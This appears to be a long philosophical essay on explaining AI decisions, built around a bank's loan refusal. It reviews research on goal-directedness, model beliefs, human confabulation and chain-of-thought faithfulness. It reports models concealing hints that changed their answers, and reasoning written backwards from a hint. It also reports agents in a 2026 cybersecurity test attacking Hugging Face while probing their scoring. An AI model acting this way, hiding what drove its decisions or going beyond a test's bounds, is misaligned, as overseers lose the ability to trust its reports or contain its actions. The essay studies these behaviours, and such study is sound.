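Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that required them to combine several abilities. They found that most of the models, which are now more than a year old, weren't fully goal-directed. This is some evidence against the view that a model does everything it can to finish its task. People aren't fully goal-directed either. For example, a loan officer who could check every payslip carefully may skim them on a Friday afternoon.

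A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changed an agent's surroundings in ways that should or shouldn't matter to its goal. The agent did about as well when the changes left the task equally difficult, and it coped with tasks where it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. But things that looked like goals could distract it even when they were irrelevant to its task. If the payslip agent behaved this way, it could still find a payslip after the employer redesigned its website, but might waste time on a button labelled "complete your profile".

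The agent's success in changed surroundings supports attributing a goal to it on Bennett's unity condition, because the goal may be the main thing its different routes to success have in common. It also supports attributing one on the instrumental account, though the distractions make predictions based on the goal less reliable. To find out whether the representational account also applies, the researchers trained probes to look for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity, before and after it reasoned about what to do. As with beliefs, finding such information would establish only part of what that account requires.

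In both studies, people gave the agent its goal. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a model can take on a goal than of whether it wants anything before someone gives it a task. This limitation matters less to the loan applicant, who wants to know what the bank's agent was trying to do with her application.

### Reasons to deny that models have beliefs

Some researchers think no result of this kind would show that a language model has beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, and one way to do that is to keep track of where food is. Similarly, a system may predict text about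 Paris better if it represents where Paris is. This shows that a model trained to predict text *could* have beliefs. Whether it does is an empirical question, as Levinstein and Herrmann had argued in 2023.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller are sceptical because a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Chalmers mentions the reply that language models may inherit the meanings of their words from the people who wrote the text. This resembles what Searle calls derived intentionality, but people inherit meanings too. Most people who talk about Gödel never met him and can refer to him only because they learned his name from somebody else.

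A more moderate view is that a chat model plays a character, and that any beliefs and goals we find belong to the character. Suppose the bank instructs a model to answer as Ruth, a cautious loan officer. Ruth believes that new jobs are risky. If the bank instead asks for Max, a reckless lender, the same weights produce a character who thinks new jobs are a good sign. It would then be odd to say that the *model* believes either thing. But we can still predict what the model will write as Ruth by asking what Ruth believes, so the character's beliefs pass the instrumental test.

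We would have a reason to attribute a belief to the model rather than its character if we found a state that stayed the same when the character changed. For example, Max might say that the applicant had never missed a repayment while a probe showed that the model still represented two missed repayments and used that information elsewhere. Similarly, we attribute the belief that a stage sword is blunt to the actor rather than the character. But Cooney found that probes work poorly on models with hidden beliefs, so probes can't yet reliably separate a model's beliefs from its character's.

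Another worry is that models are too inconsistent to have beliefs. Chalmers replies that people make many mistakes too, and that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer may just have a false belief. If its answer depends on the wording of the question, he suggests that it may have different judgements at different times and no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls *in-between believing*. A man who says his brakes are safe but won't drive down a steep hill neither clearly believes nor clearly disbelieves that they are safe.

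The bank could check for this before it let a language model assess the woman's application. It could present the same file 50 times, changing only the wording and the order of the facts. If the model recommended refusal 48 times, "it believes she is likely to default" would at least predict its recommendations well. If it recommended refusal 27 times, and recommended approval whenever the file began with her new job, that sentence would poorly explain any one refusal, even if the model wrote it in the letter.

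## Stated reasons and the causes of a decision

A loan refusal letter can give the applicant's missed repayments as the reason even if they made no difference to the decision. Researchers call a stated explanation *faithful* to the degree that it matches what produced the output. Language models sometimes give unfaithful explanations, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people often do too.

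### What people say about their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When someone asks us why we did something, we work out what would plausibly lead a person to do it, using theories that most people around us share. We get the answer right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

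In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer (here "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could remember them. But if 10% would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of those who said it didn't need the prompt, and their explanations may have been true. The experiment therefore shows that some of the explanations were wrong, but not which ones.

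In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being friendly and half saw him being cold. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said that this had made them like him less. Yet these features were essentially the same in both versions, so the students probably found them irritating because they disliked him. Similarly, a loan officer who disliked an applicant might find her account of the missed repayments unconvincing for that reason, and then sincerely cite the account as the cause of the dislike.

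In the most famous of the experiments, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 people in a shop which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and when asked about it, almost everybody denied that it had mattered.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, don't think this shows that the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. Suppose they looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each pair to the last unless it seemed worse. They would have chosen the pair on the right by judging quality, as they said. Its position would have mattered only because it determined the order in which they looked. If someone views a different flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, we wouldn't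 say that the day unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article adds that there was no good reason to prefer any of the stockings, so any reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong, which tells us little about people who do have a reason.

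These are good objections to the stocking experiment. They are less convincing against the experiment on the teacher's accent, because the students seem to have reversed cause and effect. But Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't use their results to estimate how often people are wrong in general.

### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

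*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individual people giving false explanations. The researchers showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Three times with each participant, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

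Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened, and at most 26% if we include everything they said afterwards. When they didn't notice a swap, they usually explained the choice as if they had made it. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so it can't have been their reason. Others mentioned something true only of the face they had originally chosen.

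Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. It shows that people can invent reasons without realising it and that listeners can't easily tell invented reasons from real ones, though not that people invent reasons when nobody has tricked them. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confidently invented reasons to decisions that had weak internal support, and a quick choice between two strangers' faces may often be such a decision.

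### How well people know their ordinary decisions

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied decisions more like the loan officer's. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues calculated the weights that best fitted each person's choices and compared them with the weights that person had reported.

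The correlation between the stated and calculated weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for choices between films. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44.

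People might have managed this by looking back over their choices, as an outsider could. To check, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to know something about their own decisions that an outsider can't work out, which Nisbett and Wilson doubted. But accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

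Experts do less well when the task is closer to their real work. Newell and Shanks describe a study of doctors who had decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts, each showing how much weight one doctor had given to each fact about the patients, and picked the three that looked most like their own decisions. The doctors included their own chart in the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

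This research gives us some reason to believe the loan officer when she says she refused the application because of the missed repayments and the debt, even if she decided at a glance like one of Dreyfus's experts. It also weakens the case for using human decision-makers as an example of a low standard of transparency. But Morris and colleagues could test only for the attributes they had listed. If the officer refused partly because she disliked the applicant's accent, their method would miss it, because the file doesn't record accents.

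### Hints that a model uses but doesn't mention

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to supervise the models by reading it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a statement on how far people can monitor its model GPT-6 Astra this way. Such monitoring works best if the reasoning mentions whatever affects the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't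 necessarily faithful.

The bank could run the same kind of test. Suppose a language model recommends approving 100 applications. The bank then adds a note to each file saying that the branch manager would refuse the application, and the model recommends refusing 30 of them. If the manager's opinion appears in nine of the 30 explanations, the rate of acknowledgement is 30%. The other 21 explanations might list debts and missed repayments. These could be good normative reasons for a refusal, but the files contained the same facts when the model recommended approval.

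Some of the 30 changes might have nothing to do with the manager's opinion. If a note saying that the manager was on holiday also led to six refusals, the opinion probably accounts for only about 24, so the rate becomes nine out of 24, or 38%. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar correction in their experiment with word pairs. They divided the number of students who said a pair had influenced them by the estimated number it had influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244% across words, so for some words far more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced.

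Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. A model's training predicted this rate better than its size did. The exact figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, since three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

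Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. They may instead leave it out because final answers tend to be shorter. Either way, an applicant who receives only the letter would be less likely to learn about the manager's note than an auditor who can read the reasoning.

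*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the manager's note might cause the model to write about the missed repayments, and that text might then cause it to recommend refusal. Its reasoning would correctly describe the immediate cause of the recommendation but leave out the note. The paper also argues that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it.

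Newell and Shanks make much the same objection about the stockings. The objection is reasonable if we want to know what the model was reasoning from. But the applicant wants to know why she was refused *rather than* approved, and she would have got the loan with the same missed repayments and no note.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's explanations with its internal computations, rather than with its behaviour as hint experiments do. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of computations estimates roughly how large the sum is, while another works out its last digit exactly. A sum in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

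Anthropic suggests that the model learned to *explain* arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to *do* arithmetic without that help. Nisbett and Wilson similarly argued that people explain themselves by relying on common ideas about how such things are done.

However, the mistake is about method, which belongs to the design stance. "It said 95 because that is the sum of 36 and 59" is still a good explanation. People also don't know how their brains retrieve a name, but they usually say it just came to them instead of describing a method they didn't use.

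In a second, more worrying example, Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, and gave it a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it, so the written calculation only looked like the reason for the answer. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the researchers did find internal activity that matched a step in the written reasoning.

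These findings come from a few short prompts. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce patterns that aren't in the model. Understanding a prompt of tens of words also took a few hours of work, so a bank couldn't yet check every refusal this way.

### Detecting an internal state

A model might explain itself more accurately if it could detect its own internal states. Anthropic notes in its work on introspection that researchers have found such states, including patterns that distinguish familiar people from unfamiliar ones and patterns that store words the model plans to write. But a model can have such a state without being able to report it.

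A true report isn't enough to show that an AI system can identify what caused its decision. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. If Claude had said that it planned the rhyme in advance, it would have been right. But it could have said so only because poets often plan their rhymes, in which case it would have given the same report even if it hadn't planned.

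To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the model's report depends on its internal state. In that study, researchers also inserted the concept "green", and Claude wrote a line that ended in "green". A test of introspection could insert a concept in the same way and, before the model writes any word that might reveal it, ask whether the model notices anything. The model should name the concept when it has been inserted and not otherwise. Researchers could also ask a second model that had read the same text but had no concept inserted, much as Morris and colleagues compared people with observers.

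In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on a finding by Gurnee and colleagues, who identified a set of representations in the middle layers of a language model that the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues call this set the "J-space" and compare it with the global workspace that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the human brain. Whether or not the finding bears on consciousness, it suggests that a model may be able to report some of its states and not others. A model's explanation for refusing a loan application would then be more trustworthy if the states that led to the refusal were among those it could report. If they weren't, the model might instead give the reasons loan officers usually give.

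### A motive for the July incident

We can also try to infer a system's motives without relying on the reasons it gives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how their test was scored, rather than by stealing the answers.

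This explanation is at the intentional level, and it is useful if it is right. METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. A written statement by the agents that they wanted to understand the scoring would be some evidence for the explanation, but the experiments with hints show that written reasoning can leave out factors that affected a decision. Messages between agents would be better evidence if other agents acted on them. What the agents looked for, what they ignored and when they stopped would be better still, because these don't depend on how the agents described themselves.

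It also matters which other explanations the evidence can rule out. The agents might have wanted the answers, or a high score by any means, and sought to understand the scoring only for that purpose. They might also have been exploring whatever they could reach, with no particular aim. Investigators could distinguish these explanations by running similar agents in a sealed simulation and changing what the agents know or have.

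| Supposed motive | If the instructions fully explain the scoring | If the answers are left within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the scoring | The agents stop investigating the scoring | They use the answers only to learn how the scoring works |
| Stealing the answers | They keep looking for the answers | They take them and stop looking |
| Getting a high score by any means | They use the explanation to raise their score | They submit them if that raises their score |
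| None; they explore whatever they can reach | They carry on exploring | They may open them, but don't consistently use them |

If the agents behaved as the first row predicts, the motive would pass the instrumental test and connect actions that might otherwise have little in common. It would not yet pass the representational test, which depends on the agents' internal states.

If the agents acquired this motive because training rewarded them for high scores, the motive and the training history are both useful explanations. The motive helps predict what similar agents will do in the next test, and developers can use the training history to identify what they might change.

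### Whether people and models go wrong in the same way

People and models fail in partly the same way when they explain their decisions. A model that describes carrying the 1 and a student who says "my mother uses Tide" both give an explanation that is plausible for anyone in their position, and both would probably have given it whatever process had produced their answer. People and models are also both likely to miss an influence that doesn't look like a reason.

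But in at least some ordinary decisions, people identify what influenced them better than a well-informed observer does, and the hint experiments don't show whether models do too. A model that acknowledges a hint might be recognising what influenced it, or it might be commenting on a sentence that anyone could see in the prompt.

A model may also leave out influences that a person would not want to hide. Young reports that when Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on logic puzzles, it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Training can widen the gap between a model's behavior and its stated reasons. Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

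Another difference is that a model's written reasoning can be one of the causes of its answer, since the model reads what it has written as it continues. Researchers can therefore change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young describes work in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on its answers varied widely between tasks. If the bank deleted a paragraph about missed repayments from the model's reasoning and the model still recommended refusal, that paragraph probably wasn't needed for the decision. The bank can't delete a thought from the loan officer's mind, and if it showed her the same file again without the manager's note, she would still remember the note. It would have to compare her decisions on many similar files instead.

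## What transparency can demand

When the bank refuses the woman's application, she may want to know whether the refusal was right, how to challenge it, or what she would have to change to get a loan next year. The bank's engineers may need an explanation to fix a fault, and a court may need one to decide who is to blame. These purposes call for different information, and most of them don't require the network to have beliefs or goals.

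### Five uses of an explanation

To *justify* the refusal, the bank has to give normative reasons, which are the facts that make it correct to refuse her. Suppose the bank earns £1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses £4,000 on one that she doesn't. The woman's score is 0.31, so if the score is accurate, the bank would lose an average of £550 on a loan like hers (0.69 × £1,000 − 0.31 × £4,000 = −£550). It would break even at a score of 0.20, which would explain why the managers chose that cutoff. She would probably have repaid the loan, so "the network believed she would default" is a poor summary of the case against her. The justification depends on her finances, the accuracy of the scores, the bank's interest in avoiding losses, and whether it is fair to judge people by such facts, but not on what the network believes.

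To *contest* the refusal, she needs to know what it depended on. If the missed repayments belong to another customer with the same name, she can have the file corrected only if she learns that the bank used them. She might also object that a factor is illegal, or that people with similar files got loans. A human officer's motive can matter in itself. An officer who refuses her out of contempt for her accent wrongs her even if her finances would have justified a refusal. A network without an intentional level can't feel contempt, but its score may still depend on something it shouldn't, and she can object to that.

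To *plan* a better application, she needs to know which changes would change the result. Her score would have been 0.16 without the missed repayments. If the form covers only the past year, she can wait until they no longer count. This advice is useful only if it still holds when she reapplies, so the bank should warn her if it is about to retrain the network or lower the cutoff. Talk of beliefs and goals is more helpful with the payslip agent, because if she is told "it is trying to get your March payslip", she knows what to send. She can rely on that description if it predicts the agent's behaviour well, even if the agent has no goals on a stricter account.

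Engineers who want to repair the system need a design-stance explanation that identifies which part or which training data caused the fault.

Assigning *blame* does require beliefs and goals, but these can belong to the people involved. If the managers knew that the clerks had recorded some reliable borrowers as defaulters, and used the records anyway, we can blame the managers. Having beliefs wouldn't be enough to make the network a suitable target for blame. A dog may believe there is food on the table, but we don't hold the dog morally responsible for stealing it.

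### Faults, and features without a name

Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations by reasons should normally be enough for algorithms' decisions because they are enough for people's decisions. Some critics reply that algorithms should meet a higher standard in at least two kinds of case.

The first is technical malfunction. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An automatic system had pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. At the intentional level, we could say that the system falsely believed the nose was too high and wanted to lower it. The critics point out that this omits the most important fact, that the system relied on a single sensor. Many designs could have produced the same false belief, and a safer one would not have let one broken sensor do so much damage.

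Zerilli can accept this, since he agrees that engineers need design-level explanations to repair or improve a system. Dennett's intentional stance also requires us to explain how each false belief arose. We make the same exception for people. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we attribute the shouting to the disorder, not to a wish to insult anyone. So perhaps the same standard applies to people and AI systems after all, and we should cite a decider's reasons when it is working properly and its design when it isn't.

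The critics have anticipated this reply. They say we can often inspect an algorithm's design, while we know much less about how a brain produces a particular belief. If decisions should be as transparent as we can reasonably make them, we should expect more from algorithms. We also choose how to build an algorithm and can change it fairly easily, so we are more responsible for what it does than for what another person decides.

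This is a good argument for giving engineers and regulators more information about algorithms than we could get about people, but it doesn't show that the applicant needs all of it. The bank can keep detailed test records for an auditor and still send the applicant three sentences. Zerilli and colleagues could add that people and algorithms should follow the same rule, which is to provide whatever useful information they easily can. Algorithms would then often have to provide more, without a double standard.

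The other kind of case involves networks whose inner features match no ordinary concept. Imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures made up of 1,200 pixels. One of its inner features is

*x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³

where each *x* is the value of one pixel. Suppose the network reports a dog whenever this feature is above 0.5. If all four pixels have the value 1, the feature is 1 and the network reports a dog. Doubling *x*₂ reduces the feature to 1/8, and the network no longer reports one. We might conclude that it believes a high value of *x*₂ counts against a dog. But in a picture where *x*₁ is 2, the feature is 128, and doubling *x*₂ only reduces it to 16, so the answer stays the same. The supposed belief explains one picture and fails for the next. The critics conclude that the intentional stance doesn't apply to networks like this, because it has to predict behaviour reliably,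 and that we can explain them only by their design.

Zerilli's account requires only a short explanation that predicts the outputs well enough, not a name for every inner feature. Such an explanation is easier to give for the bank's network, because its inputs are debts and repayments rather than pixels. We attribute beliefs to the officer even though her brain probably also contains many patterns of activity that we couldn't put into words. So features without names don't prove that a network has no beliefs, but they do make it hard to check whether a proposed belief matches anything inside it. An explanation that predicts most scores could still give the wrong reason for this woman's score.

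### Whether people and algorithms are equally opaque

The simpler argument against a double standard is that people are at least as opaque as algorithms, because they often invent reasons for what they did. One reply is that this argument leaves out what people do after they give a reason.

If the officer tells her colleagues that she refused the woman because of two missed repayments, they will expect her to treat the next such applicant the same way, and will ask why if she doesn't. This gives her a motive to make her later decisions fit her explanation, even if she made it up. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*, because describing our minds also commits us to thinking and acting in certain ways. Later experiments on choice blindness support the idea. When participants saw the same faces again, they tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. In another study, people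 gave reasons for a political opinion different from the one they had first expressed, and many still held the new opinion a week later.

A program that explains a network's decisions after the fact usually has no such effect on the network. If the program attributes a prisoner's risk score to his age when the network really used his ethnicity, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it, whereas the officer's might become true over time.

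According to the same reply, an expert's quick judgement may have begun as conscious reasoning. The officer may have learned as a trainee why missed repayments matter, and then applied the lesson so often that she no longer thinks about it. Her judgement would still have a rational basis, even if she couldn't state it. But people absorb prejudices in the same way, so we can't assume that an expert's habits came from good reasons.

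This reply is meant to show only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent, and that seems right. But it helps future applicants more than the woman herself. If the officer refused her because of her accent but cited the missed repayments, treating later applicants consistently wouldn't change the real reason for her refusal. It might even make the prejudice harder to detect. We would also need to test whether officers' stated reasons predict their later decisions better than programs' explanations of networks predict what those networks do.

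Zerilli's side could answer that a bank can create the missing link between the reasons it gives and its later decisions. It could compare the reasons in its letters with later scores and retrain the network if they didn't match. It could also give a language model its earlier explanations along with each new file, and test whether the model follows them. Without a safeguard like these, an explanation by reasons may mislead the applicant, who will probably assume that whoever gave the reason intends to stand by it.

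Hill is prepared to accept that AI systems are as transparent as people, but denies that this should satisfy us, because it also matters what the opaque processes might lead to. He thinks human processes are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and safe, at least in the sense that nobody will decide to turn the universe into paper clips. Some writers on AI fear that a powerful system might do that as a strange way of carrying out its instructions. The ability to give plausible reasons would make such a system more worrying, because the reasons could hide what it was doing.

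Hill's point also applies to less dramatic risks. Zerilli and colleagues said that biased software is no worse than biased people, and that regulators could require software updates much as they require professionals to keep up their training. Hill thinks this is a powerful reply if algorithms are racist only in the ways people are. But an algorithm might discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for.

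In the loan case, suppose a clerk's software enters 999 when it doesn't know how many months an applicant has been in her job. The network could treat this as 83 years of steady employment and give her an excellent score. Even a tired or prejudiced loan officer wouldn't make this mistake. If the code appears in one file out of 500, the explanation "the network favours people with long employment and few missed repayments" could still predict nearly all the scores. It would then meet Zerilli's requirement that an explanation predict significantly better than chance, but it wouldn't reveal the fault.

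Hill's argument supports close testing of algorithms, particularly on unusual cases, but it less clearly supports giving applicants longer explanations. An engineer could find the 999 error by running strange files through the network, without understanding its weights. Hill may also be too generous to people, since human prejudice has differed greatly between times and places, and lenders have often hidden it. His argument is strongest for systems that can act in many ways their makers didn't foresee, and weaker for a network that can only return a number between 0 and 1.

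### Explaining the design and its goals

Someone who thinks the network has no beliefs or goals can still offer the applicant several kinds of explanation. The most direct is to describe what data the system uses, how the data affect the score, and how engineers trained and tested it. This accurately answers questions about causes, but a full account would be far too long for most applicants.

An explanation of how a system works can also leave out whether the system does what it should. An algorithm in the United States directed extra care to patients with high expected medical costs, treating cost as a measure of medical need. Among patients with the same expected costs, Black patients were sicker. Someone could have understood exactly how the algorithm estimated costs without realising that cost was a poor measure of need.

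Loi and colleagues try to fill this gap with a four-part proposal that includes the designers' goals. In the loan case, the bank would first state what it wants the network to achieve and who benefits. It would then explain how it made that goal measurable. For example, "default" could mean one late payment or three months without a payment. They give the example of an airline predicting which customers it will lose. If it counts everyone who brings in no revenue for a year as lost, it will include people who are still flying on free tickets. The bank would also have to publish test results and show that it applies the same rule to everyone.

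This gives the public something to argue about. Customers could object that the bank's definition of default is too strict, or that the network makes more mistakes about one group than another. A statement about what would have changed one person's score can't reveal either problem, and it can even mislead. Loi and colleagues point out that changing an applicant's race might change a loan decision even though the designers had included race to make the predictions fairer.

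They also consider applicants who are refused but would have repaid, as the woman probably would. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they argue that just institutions can make individual outcomes just. If the bank's goals are reasonable, its network serves them well enough, and it applies the network consistently, then even its mistaken refusals are justified. They compare this to a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery. If the head physician's son gets the treatment without entering the lottery, the hospital no longer treats everyone with equal respect.

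This mainly justifies the practice, but the applicant is asking about her own case. Suppose she missed repayments because of a computer failure at another bank. The network might be accurate on average, and the bank might treat everyone with the same file alike, but she can show that the usual inference from missed repayments doesn't apply to her. Loi and colleagues would be right to reject an exception for her alone, but a rule that let anyone present such evidence would also be consistent. To use this rule, she would have to know that the missed repayments affected her score, so the bank would need to tell her something about her own case as well as its general goals.

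What a network learns can also differ from what its designers want. A network trained to tell wolves from huskies may learn to recognise snow instead, if most of the wolves in its training pictures are standing in it. Publishing test results helps only if the tests include pictures of huskies in snow, which such a network would mistake for wolves.

### Reasons for the person who decides

Another option is to describe the system's output as though the system had reasons for it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recommend this when a person considers a system's advice and makes the final decision. Their argument is about blame. Someone is directly responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, and whether she is can depend on how we describe the action.

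In their example, a manager named Herbert decides which job applicants stay in the running. He rejects April, a Black woman, because an accredited system advised it. The system is biased against Black women. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. He therefore isn't directly responsible for the discrimination, and there may be nobody else to blame. If the system had shown him which facts about April affected its advice, he could have become suspicious, for example if he noticed that it relied on her college and postcode.

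Explanations also matter when the person and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert had independently placed April among the top three candidates because of her grades, languages and experience abroad. The system may have ranked her lower because it is biased, or because it found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so he would be guessing whether he overruled the system or followed it. Listening to the system only when it agrees with him wouldn't solve the problem, because he would then have no use for its advice.

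Baum and colleagues think the system should provide its *motivating* reasons, the considerations that led to its advice, because Herbert needs to detect any mistakes in them. On their functional account, information counts as a motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. We could call these "as if" reasons, since they would have been a person's reasons if she had decided on the same basis.

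This would be useful to a loan officer who reviews the network's scores. If she learns that the woman's short time in her job raised the score, she can check whether the woman only moved to a better-paid position. But the functional account may count too many things as reasons. The 999 in the employment box also helps determine the output, and so does the faulty reading in the Boeing. We could say that the network took the 999 as evidence of long employment, but actually a large number passed through some multiplications. If every input that moves a score counts as a reason, calling them reasons adds nothing to a list of inputs. If only some of them do, we need a way to tell which ones the network treated as *favouring* a result, and that seems to require the intentional level again.

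In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend a bolder claim, that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's output by the system's own practical reasons. They start from the fact that we use such systems because they work so well for us. Success alone doesn't seem enough to show that a system has reasons, since calculators also work well for us. Success in many different situations that have only a goal in common is better evidence. The payslip agent might succeed in this way, but the bank's network doesn't.

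### Good reasons, whatever caused the output

The most radical option is to ask only whether the output is correct, not what produced it. A second program would write the best case for the network's recommendation, using normative reasons. A person would then evaluate the case and decide. It wouldn't matter if the network had reached its recommendation in a completely different way.

Defenders of this option give the example of Dave, who has late-stage cancer. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy, which might give him a few more years. A system recommends palliative care instead, partly because of Dave's ethnicity. If the doctor learns only this, she may dismiss the recommendation as prejudice. But Dave comes from a culture in which sharing food is central, and chemotherapy would probably take away his enjoyment of eating. Ethnicity was a stand-in for this. Once somebody points out what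 he would lose, Dave and the doctor can see why palliative care suits him better.

This shows that knowing the cause of a recommendation isn't always enough to evaluate it, and can even be misleading. Similarly, we can often judge a person's argument without knowing what led them to make it.

The second program could make unfair decisions look reasonable. Suppose the network refuses Black applicants with credit scores below 720, but refuses white applicants only if their scores are below 660. The second program could tell a Black applicant with a score of 680 that the bank requires 720, which by itself would be reasonable. Defenders reply that the bank should audit its explanations. If the bank finds that it told one applicant the minimum was 720 but lent to a similar applicant with 670, it has discovered the unfairness without examining the network.

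But the audit depends on finding two people who are similar in every relevant way. The bank's files contain several dozen facts about each applicant, so a program whose task is to defend each recommendation can usually find some difference to mention, such as less time in a job or more savings. Each letter might be sensible, and no two would contradict each other. To investigate whether race caused the output, an auditor could change the applicant's race in the file, or the facts that stand in for it, and run the network again.

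Defenders also say that a careful reader can reject bad arguments, because a program that has to defend a mistake will probably give a false or illogical reason. This may be true of some mistakes, but the racist refusal came with a true statement about the applicant's credit score. The research on hints also shows that a language model can give a detailed explanation that leaves out what changed its answer.

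Advice based on such an explanation may not work either. If a letter cites missed repayments when the score depended on the applicant's postcode, a year of perfect repayments might not get her a loan. Defenders answer that the person in charge would see no good reason to refuse her and would overrule the network. But the bank in the example refuses every application that scores above 0.20, so nobody would be there to overrule it.

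| What the bank provides | To justify | To contest | To plan | To repair | To assign blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's beliefs and goals, as Zerilli and colleagues first proposed | Only if they are also good reasons | Yes, if they match what moved the score | Yes, if they predict well | Rarely enough | Helps show what its users could have known |
| How the system works | Not without a further argument | Yes | Yes, if brief enough | Yes | Helps show who could have prevented a fault |
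| The designers' goals and test results (Loi and colleagues) | Yes, for the practice as a whole | The rule, but not an error in one file | Very little | May reveal a fault but not its cause | Yes, for designers and managers |
| "As if" motivating reasons (Baum and colleagues) | Helps a reviewer judge the advice | Yes, if accurate | Often | May reveal a fault | Yes, for the person who reviews the advice |
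| Normative reasons, whatever caused the output | Yes, if they are sound | Only the reasons stated | Only if a person can overrule the network | No | Only for the person who accepts them |

### What European law requires

European law already gives some applicants a right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading judgment on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

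The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. But the information it gave her, including her score, suggested that her credit was very good.

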